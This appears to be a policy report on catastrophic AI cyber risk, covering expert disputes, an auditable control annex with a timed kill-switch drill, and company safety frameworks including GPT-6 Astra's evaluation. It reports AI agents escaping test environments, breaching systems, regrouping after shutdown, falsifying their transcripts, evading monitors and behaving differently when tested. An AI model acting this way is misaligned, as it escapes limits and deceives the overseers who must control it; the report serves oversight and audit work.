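Two of the practitioners who spoke to Axios focused on this kind of harm. Rahul Madduluri, chief technology officer of the security company Doppel, said persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson, the CISO of the software company Ivanti, said a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", since thousands of agents making adequate decisions very quickly could cause real disruption. Neither argued that agents could take over the whole internet. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent endless plots if they never have to show how an idea would work in reality.

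All of them work for companies that sell technology or security services, so commercial interest does not explain why they disagree. Guerrero-Saade also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, but he still called the Hugging Face attack negligence on OpenAI's part. Amodei has interests too, since he runs an AI company and wants governments to hold its rivals to the first step of his plan.

Part of the hostile reaction comes from the profession's history. Security staff use the term FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt) for vendors' practice of selling products by predicting digital disaster. Ten days before Amodei's essay appeared, Martin's newsletter mocked AI companies for spreading FUD. It also complained that nobody with cybersecurity experience had contributed to METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which Amodei relied on for the botnet claim. METR's investigators were well placed to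 study why the agents cooperated, but the claim also depends on how far agents can spread through defended networks, which network defenders are better placed to judge.

Other practitioners worry that fear of a takeover distracts from ordinary failures. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, cites an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal to argue that the real danger is mundane, and that AI companies' fixation on a future "machine god" makes it worse. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency, told CyberScoop that companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect odd behaviour, though doing so sacrifices some speed and ability. These measures would help against both dangers. For example, keeping test agents off the internet prevents small breaches and removes the first step towards a large one.

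The objections do not rule out a narrower version of Amodei's warning. Agents working from rented or stolen computers could plausibly keep a large botnet supplied with new flaws to exploit, or attack a supplier that millions of organisations rely on. One attack on the scale of NotPetya would cause about ten times the billion-dollar loss in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The evidence does not show how likely such an attack is.

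### Turning the worry into a forecast

Amodei's claim would be hard to prove wrong. If September 2027 passes without a giant botnet, he could say that a capable swarm existed but was well behaved, or that companies had slowed down in time. Both explanations might be true, but a security team can plan little around a warning that fits every outcome. A paper from Harvard University's Belfer Center contains nine falsifiable predictions, so readers can later count how many came true.

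In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarises the September essay as a three-step plan without mentioning the botnet. Amodei also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. That is a fair reason not to give a single number, but he could still give separate estimates for a world in which companies adopt his plan and one in which they do not.

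Engineers could test the technical part of the claim by building a sealed copy of 1,000 varied company networks, with working defences and a human response team, and releasing a swarm of the best available AI agents into it. A forecaster who believed Amodei might predict that by September 2027 the agents would still control more than half of the networks after 30 days, while a sceptic might predict fewer than 50 networks. A forecast for the real internet could be that by the same date investigators will have confirmed a botnet of at least a million devices that used AI to find new flaws and recovered from an attempt to shut it down.

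Such a test would be expensive, and a sealed copy could not reproduce the response of every network operator and police force. But it would measure how fast agents spread and how long they last against defenders, which the Hugging Face attack could not show. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have much the same access as its employees. These evaluators would be well placed to check which models took part and whether the company reported the full result.

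## Writing controls for catastrophic AI risk that an auditor can check

Monitoring agents and limiting their permissions, as Matt Hartman recommends, reduces risk only if companies do it properly, and outsiders usually have to take their word for it. The Cloud Security Alliance, the non-profit that published the April briefing for security chiefs, wants auditors to check. In June 2026 it began work on the Catastrophic Risk Annex, a set of controls against the worst AI failures, due in December 2027. Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had earlier proposed adapting existing security frameworks to frontier AI.

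### The matrix, the questionnaire and the registry

The annex will extend the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of safeguards. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, by the alliance's chief technology officer (Catteddu, 2025), presents it as a way to develop and use AI securely. The current version has 247 control objectives in 18 subject areas, according to *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (Virtualization Review, 2026). Thirteen of the objectives cover the security of the model itself, including its weights. Each organisation selects the controls that fit its role. For example, a hospital that buys a chatbot can't protect the model's weights, but it can decide which patient records the chatbot may read.

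Companies show that they meet these controls through STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), the alliance's assurance programme. STAR began in 2011 as a public registry where cloud companies described their security by answering just over 140 questions, as Dark Reading's *CSA Rolls Out Security Trust and Assurance Registry on Cloud Providers* reported at the time. The AI version has 320 questions. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a company chooses a level of assurance, answers the questionnaire on how its AI service implements the controls, and submits the answers for publication. At the higher level it also hires an outside auditor, who usually builds on an audit the company already needs, such as one against ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security.

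A registry entry can therefore mean three quite different things:

| Entry | Who checked the answers | What a buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Nobody outside the company | How the company says it meets each control |
| Level 1 with a "Valid-AI-ted" badge | Scoring software | The written answers met the alliance's scoring standard |
| Level 2 | Scoring software and an outside auditor | An auditor also assessed the company |

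The registry publishes the submitted documents as well as the level and badges, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*. A buyer can therefore find out in minutes whether a supplier claims to test its backups. Qvalia, which has a listing for its cloud service, says anyone can download its full assessment without asking, so buyers don't have to send their own questionnaire.

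Other entries offer less. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Customer Solution* (2020) shows a Level 1 self-assessment, made up of yes/no questions, for a cloud service that joined the registry in November 2020. It uses version 3.1 of the questionnaire, while Qvalia's assessment follows version 4.1 of the controls. A buyer who knew only that both companies were on the registry would miss the difference. Still, Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026), a commentary, calls STAR one of the rare security frameworks that purchasing teams, auditors and regulators take seriously. That recognition gives the annex an advantage over a new standard unfamiliar to customers.

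### From a scenario to a test

In *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance argues that many existing controls are too abstract to check, too static to cover what a system does while it is running, or too narrow for failures that spread from one system to another. Its plan for the annex has five main steps:

1. List catastrophic scenarios, such as people losing oversight of an AI system.
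2. Find the controls in the matrix that already apply to them.
3. Write new controls for the gaps, including limits on what agents may do alone, rules for the tools they use, and containment.
4. Define what evidence a company must produce and how an assessor will test each control.
5. Try the controls in pilot audits of AI companies, cloud providers and other businesses.

The second step should save work, because some controls apply to almost any scenario. Two examples are "Independent Assessments" and "Remediation", both included in Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, which lists an earlier version of the matrix.

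The fourth step will decide whether the annex is useful. A control has to be specific enough that a company could clearly fail it, and "maintain human oversight" is too vague for that. One of the plan's examples requires a company to show that an agent can't get around a human approval step. The others test whether restrictions on actions stop an agent from gaining more power, whether the company can detect unexpected behaviour, and whether kill switches and rollback (restoring an earlier state) "function under pressure". Acceptable evidence would include logs from running systems, red-team results and incident drills.

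### Halting 500 agents on a Sunday night

The alliance does not appear to have published a draft control by December 2026, so the following example is illustrative. It shows how an auditor would assess the kill switch, from scenario to verdict.

In the scenario, an AI developer runs 500 agents over a weekend, and some of them break out of the test environment and use stolen passwords to get into another company's systems. Suppose the existing controls require an incident plan and careful management of passwords, but set no time limit for stopping an agent. A new control could set one: "At any hour, staff on duty can stop every agent in a run and cancel its passwords within 20 minutes of the first alert, without the agents' cooperation." That is shorter than the 29 minutes that intruders took on average, according to CrowdStrike, to move beyond the first compromised machine.

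The auditor would first read the plan, check who is on duty and examine the logs of earlier drills, then order an unannounced drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The company's red team would start 500 harmless decoy agents on the real system and give a few of them a scheduled task that restarts them. To add pressure, a manager would argue that stopping the run would waste a week of expensive computing.

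| Measure | Requirement | First drill | Second drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to the alert | | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time to decide to stop the run | | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time to stop the last agent | | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Total time, including cancelling passwords | At most 20 minutes | 32 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Agents that restart within 24 hours | None | 6 | None |
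| Result | | Fail | Pass |

The switch worked equally well in both drills. The company failed the first because the engineer on duty waited for permission and nobody had looked for scheduled tasks. Before the second, it authorised the engineer to stop a run without waiting for approval and required staff to search for anything that could restart the agents.

OpenAI had similar weaknesses. On-call staff let a test continue after an alert in June, and agents regrouped soon after the July rebuild. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had a way to stop its agents would have missed both problems.

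The 20-minute limit is a judgement, however. The fastest intruder CrowdStrike recorded needed 27 seconds, so a company could pass this drill and still be far too slow. The experts who write the real controls will have to set many such limits with little data, and a limit that most companies already meet won't make those companies safer.

### Many professionals don't know how fast they could stop an AI system

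ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked more than 3,400 people in these and related jobs how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Fifty-six percent didn't know. Thirty-two percent thought they could do it within an hour, and 7 percent said it would take longer. A company that took the full hour would exceed the time limit in the illustrative drill by 40 minutes.

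A respondent who answered "don't know", such as a privacy officer, may have a colleague in operations who knows how fast the organisation could disconnect a chatbot. The 32 percent figure is also based on what respondents believe, because ISACA didn't time anyone. Most of these organisations probably use AI made by others, so we can learn little from the poll about whether a frontier developer could stop hundreds of its own agents.

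Other answers from the poll support the same conclusion, though. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39 percent didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12 percent said their organisation had such a process and tested it regularly. Thirty-six percent said that people approve most of the AI's actions in advance. ISACA sells credentials in AI audit and AI security management, so it benefits from concern about the problem, but the 12 percent is a strong argument for drills, since most organisations in the poll could offer an auditor a document at best.

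### The project in December 2026

Under the April plan, the alliance was due to finish wording the controls in September and should now be developing tests. The tests would cover resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), enforcement of tool restrictions, and the reliability of rollback and containment. Pilot audits and assessor training would run from January to June 2027. The first public registry entries and a report on the state of catastrophic-risk controls would follow by December.

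The alliance has also published a looser timetable on the project's web page, Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, in which experts write controls until some point in 2027 and pilot audits take place that same year. A delay in writing the controls would leave less time to revise them after the pilots, which will show whether two auditors would reach the same verdict. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) noted that the first announcement contained no control text, and neither did the August press release.

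The money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds long-term AI safety work, according to Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*. The project page lists it as the founding benefactor but gives no amount. The grant means the authors don't have to depend on the AI companies they want to audit, but the funder already takes catastrophic AI risk seriously, which could influence the choice of scenarios. The alliance's chief executive, Jim Reavis, said the technical specifications and assurance programmes it announced would let organisations "say yes to agentic AI without losing control of it". Because the alliance wants companies to adopt agents, it may find it hard to write controls that most of them would fail.

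A group of experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security is to write the controls and look for weaknesses in them. This mix addresses a complaint by both Rob T. Lee and Ciaran Martin in September that people without security experience were leading the assessment of AI dangers. But the project page names only the two co-leads, Catteddu and John Yeoh, both executives of the alliance, so outsiders can't judge the balance between the three fields. The page describes the group as already at work, while the August press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) said it would convene. Qualified experts and members of the executive advisory committee of the alliance's AI foundation can join. If AI companies hold seats on that committee, they could help write the controls that auditors will later apply to them.

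### How much risk remains after a pass

An audit shows that a safeguard exists and worked when tested, but not how large the remaining risk is. Suppose a company passes 20 halt drills in a row. If each drill has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of 20 straight passes is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 14 percent, so the drills can't rule out a halt switch that fails one time in eight. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 percent would take about 300 drills without a failure, and few companies would interrupt their work that often.

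Even a perfect failure rate does not measure how often agents will break out or how much harm they would do before staff stopped them. Measuring it would still improve on current practice, because drill results could replace some of the guesses experts made in SaferAI's loss models about the chance that each step of an attack would succeed.

Scope may be a more serious problem, because it is easier to exploit. STAR for AI is meant for companies that build, deploy or embed AI in the services they offer. Yet most of the agents on OpenAI's improvised message board ran on a model that the company did not plan to release. If the annex keeps STAR's scope, a developer could earn a listing for its public products while no auditor looked at its most dangerous model. In September, a coalition letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) called for more examination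 of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally. The annex could meet that demand by making any model that runs as an agent subject to audit, whether or not customers can use it.

A result also becomes outdated. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue in *The Law of Evaluation* that AI governance needs continuing evaluation rather than occasional tests. OpenAI's experiment after the July attack supports this, because models behaved far better with the software and standing instructions used in its customers' versions. A company that removed those instructions a week after its audit would be running a system the auditor had never tested. The annex could require a new test after any major change, and the logs planned as evidence could reveal such changes between audits.

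### A model that recognises the auditor

A capable model may behave well because it suspects a test. Such a belief can also lead to bad behaviour, as when Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software after persuading itself that it was in a simulation. An auditor who sees only good behaviour in an obvious test therefore learns little about how the model acts elsewhere.

The kill switch largely avoids this problem, because cutting off computing power and cancelling passwords do not require the model to cooperate. The decoy agents in the drill could be simple scripts, but the auditor would need to give them every survival method a real agent might try, and a clever agent could think of one the auditor had missed.

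The planned tests of jailbreak resistance depend much more on the model. Assessors could make the tests harder to recognise by mixing them with ordinary work and choosing the timing themselves, but they could not be sure that the model hadn't recognised them. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts, so an auditor should rely only on logs that the agents can't alter. An annex that relies mainly on containment would therefore support firmer conclusions than one that tries to certify a model's good behaviour.

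### When certificates reward paperwork

STAR shows how a certificate can become a poor measure of security. Self-assessments vary in quality and customers have to interpret them, according to SecurityBrief UK. The alliance is addressing this with software that scores the written answers against its guidance. Companies get comments on each control and can revise and resubmit, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* explains. The comments may lead a company to fix a weak safeguard, or only to describe it better.

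A company can pass an outside audit and still have controls that fail in practice. The American retailer Target passed an audit against the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. By mid-December, criminals had copied the details of about 40 million cards from its tills. Target's monitoring tools had raised alerts, but staff didn't act on them. A drill that timed the response to an alert might have exposed that weakness.

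There is also evidence for certification. The British government reports that organisations with the controls of its Cyber Essentials scheme, which covers basic measures such as prompt updates and secure settings, make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. Part of that difference is probably because careful organisations are more likely to adopt the scheme. Even so, simple safeguards that someone checks appear to prevent many ordinary attacks. Because catastrophes are much rarer than ordinary attacks, a similar record could not show within a few years whether the annex had prevented one, but it could show whether certified companies have fewer small escapes and stop them sooner.

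Auditors also have a reason to be lenient, because they depend on the companies that hire them. They may lose the next contract if they are strict, and may never face the consequences of a lax audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee has analysed a bill that would create a public list of AI auditors and set rules against conflicts of interest. The annex could help by publishing precise pass marks, which leave auditors less room to favour the company. It could also require companies to publish their failed drills along with the passes.

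### Auditors hired before the standard exists

AI companies will need auditors long before the annex is complete. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have each promised the White House to hire an external safety auditor by 31 December 2026. Each company is also to announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by that date, with its minimum internal standards for those controls due a month later. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

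The alliance plans to finish the annex a year after the auditors start, so at first they could be checking each company against its own rules. A developer with modest standards could pass while a stricter rival failed. The best argument for the annex is that a shared set of controls would let customers and governments compare the two.

Other organizations may develop auditable controls before the alliance does. In October, the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said the institute would work with developers on practices and controls that could later inform formal technical standards. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that private audits are not enough for the most advanced models. It proposes combining companies' own evaluations with assessments by qualified outsiders and mandatory government testing before release.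 The alliance could make its work useful sooner by publishing a few finished controls, such as a timed halt, while the experts write the rest.

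## How AI companies judge the same risks

Until outside standards such as the Catastrophic Risk Annex are ready, AI companies judge their most dangerous models mainly by rules they wrote themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish these rules as safety frameworks, which share a basic method. The company names a catastrophic outcome and sets a capability threshold, which is the ability a model would need to cause that outcome or help someone else cause it. The company then tests its new models. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards before release or, for the most dangerous abilities, during development.

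### What the companies count as a catastrophe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That financial threshold is at least 200 times the one in California's legal definition. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the worst outcomes, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and gives no figures. Both companies address California's lower thresholds separately, OpenAI in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

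OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it meets five criteria. The path to harm must be plausible, the relevant ability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be something nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

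These criteria leave out much of what worried respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey. People who gradually hand over decisions to AI suffer no immediate harm, and the loss is hard to measure. OpenAI also studies whether a model could copy itself and resist shutdown, but has not set a separate threshold for that ability.

### Three companies' cyber thresholds

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. A model is "High" if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for instance by automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" (systems set up to resist attack). It is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws and write working exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if, given a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target.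 According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company released its first High model in February 2026. OpenAI released its first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra, in September.

A model meets Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", as quoted in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, classifies this as a capability threshold, but applying it requires an estimate of harm. The quoted wording does not quantify "sufficient" or "severe".

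The same February report quotes Anthropic's threshold as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Anthropic's July 2026 policy no longer has a cyber threshold. Its table covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research, so it gives no cyber rating to Claude Mythos Preview, whose exploits prompted the April briefing, or to its successors. Anthropic still restricted access to Mythos Preview, so it can be cautious without a threshold, but outsiders have no published cyber threshold to hold it to.

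### How a scenario becomes a test

The Frontier Model Forum describes how its members build cyber threat scenarios. A company first uses past attacks, expert surveys and workshops to identify the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. It then writes a scenario that specifies the attacker, the flaw exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Next it looks for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers and where AI would help them most. Finally, it chooses tests for those steps and revises the scenario as evidence arrives.

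Suppose an AI company is assessing the risk that a criminal gang could cause another cyberattack like NotPetya. The gang can rent malware and buy stolen passwords, but it can't find an unknown flaw in software that millions of companies use. The company would test whether its model can find and exploit such a flaw. If the model can, the company might train it to refuse such requests, monitor users who make them, and give only vetted users access to the full ability.

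A security team would recognise this procedure, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends familiar tools such as MITRE's ATT&CK. But the companies consider a narrower range of attackers. Most of their thresholds concern either unskilled people who get a lot of help or attacks that need no human. The forum acknowledges that the frameworks generally don't address what highly skilled, well-resourced groups could do with AI, though these groups may be able to cause the most harm. Three of SaferAI's nine loss models concern such attackers.

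A single test rarely shows whether a model has reached a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining evidence on whether the model can plan attacks, find zero-day flaws, write complex malware, gain higher privileges and attack hardened targets without help. It concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough.

### GPT-6 Astra, from test to release

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the later results, including these comparisons with the company's previous model:

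| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 targets modelled on parts of internal systems | 1 | 10 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| FrontierCyber | Solve 226 challenges involving real software and hardware | 34 | 86 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete 10 long attack tasks at least once | 6 | 9 |

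Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. OpenAI suspected that recalling known flaws had helped Astra. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then broke in using a different published flaw that it remembered. The testers therefore assembled a new set of 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

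OpenAI's own experts then gave Astra a goal, source code, standard tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. In a separate test, Astra took at most 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control.

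The FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench results came from Irregular, which had supplied the test environment in Anthropic's three incidents. In Irregular's tests, Astra found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. It solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges.

OpenAI nevertheless rated Astra Critical. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's main examples were one browser and one operating system, so a stricter reading might have left Astra at High. OpenAI's cautious reading is sensible, because tests show only the minimum a model can do. But another company could apply the same wording to the same results and reach the opposite decision.

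OpenAI next asked whether safeguards could make a release acceptable. It considered three cyber catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions. It asked whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needed. It also considered attacks that Astra might start on its own.

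Safeguards against misuse begin with the model's refusals. In a set of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Separate monitoring software can block an answer or stop an agent. OpenAI gives vetted defenders more freedom through its Daybreak Blue programme, which raises Astra's completion rate for demonstration exploits from 2.4 to 92 percent. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on the vetting, and OpenAI lists the hijacking of trusted users' accounts among the threats it considered.

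OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack on its own by setting traps with the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. Without its usual safeguards, Sol targeted forbidden systems in 56 percent of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added that the absence of failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings. Astra was also better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and it sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to. These abilities weaken a safeguard that depends partly on reading the model's reasoning.

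OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, reviewed the safeguards and made a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decided the safeguards were sufficient, and the company released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI's framework commits it to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, it restarted a large training run for future versions. OpenAI can argue that its new controls met the required standard, but it wrote that standard, applied it and judged the result itself within a month.

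### Where companies and practitioners differ

AI companies and security practitioners differ mainly in whether they measure ability or expected harm. In SaferAI's loss formula, a capability test helps most in estimating the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and much less in estimating how many attackers there are or how much damage they do. In SaferAI's ransomware example, full access to the best AI of 2025 added about $143 million to the gangs' yearly damage, calculated by simple multiplication. If safeguards kept nine gangs in ten from using the AI, the added loss would be roughly $14 million, even though the model's ability would be the same.

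AI companies assess their safeguards, but the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests doesn't estimate the harm that remains. Anthropic comes closer to a security team's approach in its Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. In each report, the company must analyse the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If it relies on the argument that rivals create similar risks anyway, its board and an independent trust must also approve the report.

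AI companies have much more access to the models than security practitioners do. They can test a model before release, switch off its refusals and read its reasoning, while most security chiefs had no access to Mythos Preview. Practitioners know more about the organizations an attack would hit, such as a hospital that can't restart its admissions system during the day, but neither kind of knowledge is enough to estimate the harm.

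The two groups also treat existing defences differently. Companies' thresholds often refer to well-protected targets, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that the simulated networks used in tests have no defenders. A model that succeeds on these networks might fail against a company that monitors its logs. Underestimating the danger is an equally important error, because many real targets are poorly protected. The amateur in Addis Ababa succeeded before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. A model that falls short of the top threshold could still threaten a hospital with unpatched servers.

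OpenAI expects defences to improve, but its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the advantage AI currently gives defenders may be brief. Estimates of risk therefore depend on the period they cover. A company mostly decides about one model at a time, near its release, whereas a security team estimates losses over a year and the national security survey asked about periods of ten years or more. A decision that a model is safe enough to release does not count the added risk from later models, or from rivals that reach the same ability with weaker safeguards.

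Commercial interest can bias both groups, often in opposite directions. An AI company can start selling a model once it decides the safeguards are sufficient, while a security vendor gains customers when the danger looks greater. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI attached conditions, including that doing so must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

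AI companies do not always yield to commercial pressure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face attack and the discovery of Astra's abilities. The company also estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors. These are real costs, although a Critical rating is also a sign to customers that the model is unusually powerful.

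### The dispute over thresholds

The companies' best argument for capability thresholds is that a model's abilities can be tested, while the probability of an event that has never happened is largely a guess. SaferAI's range for losses from AI-assisted ransomware was too wide to help a company much in deciding whether to release a model. Thresholds also let a company prepare before anyone is hurt, and commit to a response before a valuable product is waiting for release. The Frontier Model Forum makes the argument about measurement, but concedes that capability thresholds measure risk less directly than thresholds based on likelihood and severity.

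That concession is close to SaferAI's main criticism, that a company can't determine from a test of ability whether its safeguards are enough. Vague wording makes this worse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 version, calls the standard for High safeguards "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a similar problem with thresholds that depend on "significant" or "meaningful" uplift, because each developer decides what those words mean.

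Companies can also set very different thresholds for the same danger. One way to reach OpenAI's top level for AI research is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep that up for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, with a different baseline and other conditions. A company that moved three times as fast might cross Anthropic's threshold but remain well short of OpenAI's.

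Companies can also rewrite their rules as their models approach the limits. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were late, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework after the warning about Astra. Some revision is necessary, since OpenAI has already retired cyber tests that had become too easy for its models. But a commitment is much less useful if the company can change it when it becomes hard to keep.

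OpenAI and Anthropic are both moving towards broader arguments about risk than a threshold provides. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its long-term goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic similarly recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely. Such an argument addresses risk more directly than a test score does, but it is harder to audit than a rule that staff must stop every agent within 20 minutes. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument.

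A threshold can work as a trigger for action even if it measures risk badly. Astra's rating led OpenAI to encrypt copies of the model, isolate its test systems and delay some work. The rating is much less useful to a government or security chief who needs to know how much danger remains after release.

### What outside reviewers have found

Outsiders are beginning to check these judgements. On 16 November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. None of the four is primarily a cybersecurity company, so choosing them may not resolve Ciaran Martin's complaint about the lack of security experience behind METR's Hugging Face report.

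Anthropic's policy treats automated AI research as a catastrophic risk because it could produce new dangers faster than people can prepare for them. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress, AI is a plausible main cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

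Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, more computing power and better methods normally improve training ninefold in a year. Doubling that rate would improve it 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold.

In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and judged that it understated how much the company's research had accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with the research.

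Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. This moved the company towards METR's view of the danger. Anthropic based the statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It did not say that its current models had already caused the required acceleration.

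METR's estimate has limits too. Well-specified tasks are easier to score than open-ended research, so progress on them may not represent progress as a whole. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR on the central point.

Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. It requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and its redactions prevent outsiders from judging the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. The policy also warns against choosing reviewers who depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their success. METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, which helps it compare the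 two companies but also gives it access that it could lose.

Anthropic has crossed the threshold at which it recommends roughly SL4 security for the industry, but doing so has not committed the company to that level. Security reviews reported in December placed Anthropic at least one level lower.

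## How government bodies judge the same risks

Government bodies don't sell AI models, but they often depend on AI companies for access to them. Their intelligence analysts weigh secret and public evidence about attackers, and their technical institutes test models directly. Governments have also asked panels of scientists to review the published research.

### Probability in words

In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend against cyber attacks, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The assessment draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. It covers only intrusions into computer systems, so it does not assess biological weapons or loss of control.

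British intelligence analysts express likelihood in seven fixed terms. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the approximate percentages behind them, and the NCSC used six of the seven for AI:

| Term | Probability | What the NCSC applied it to, for the period to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence |
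| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Nothing |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish |
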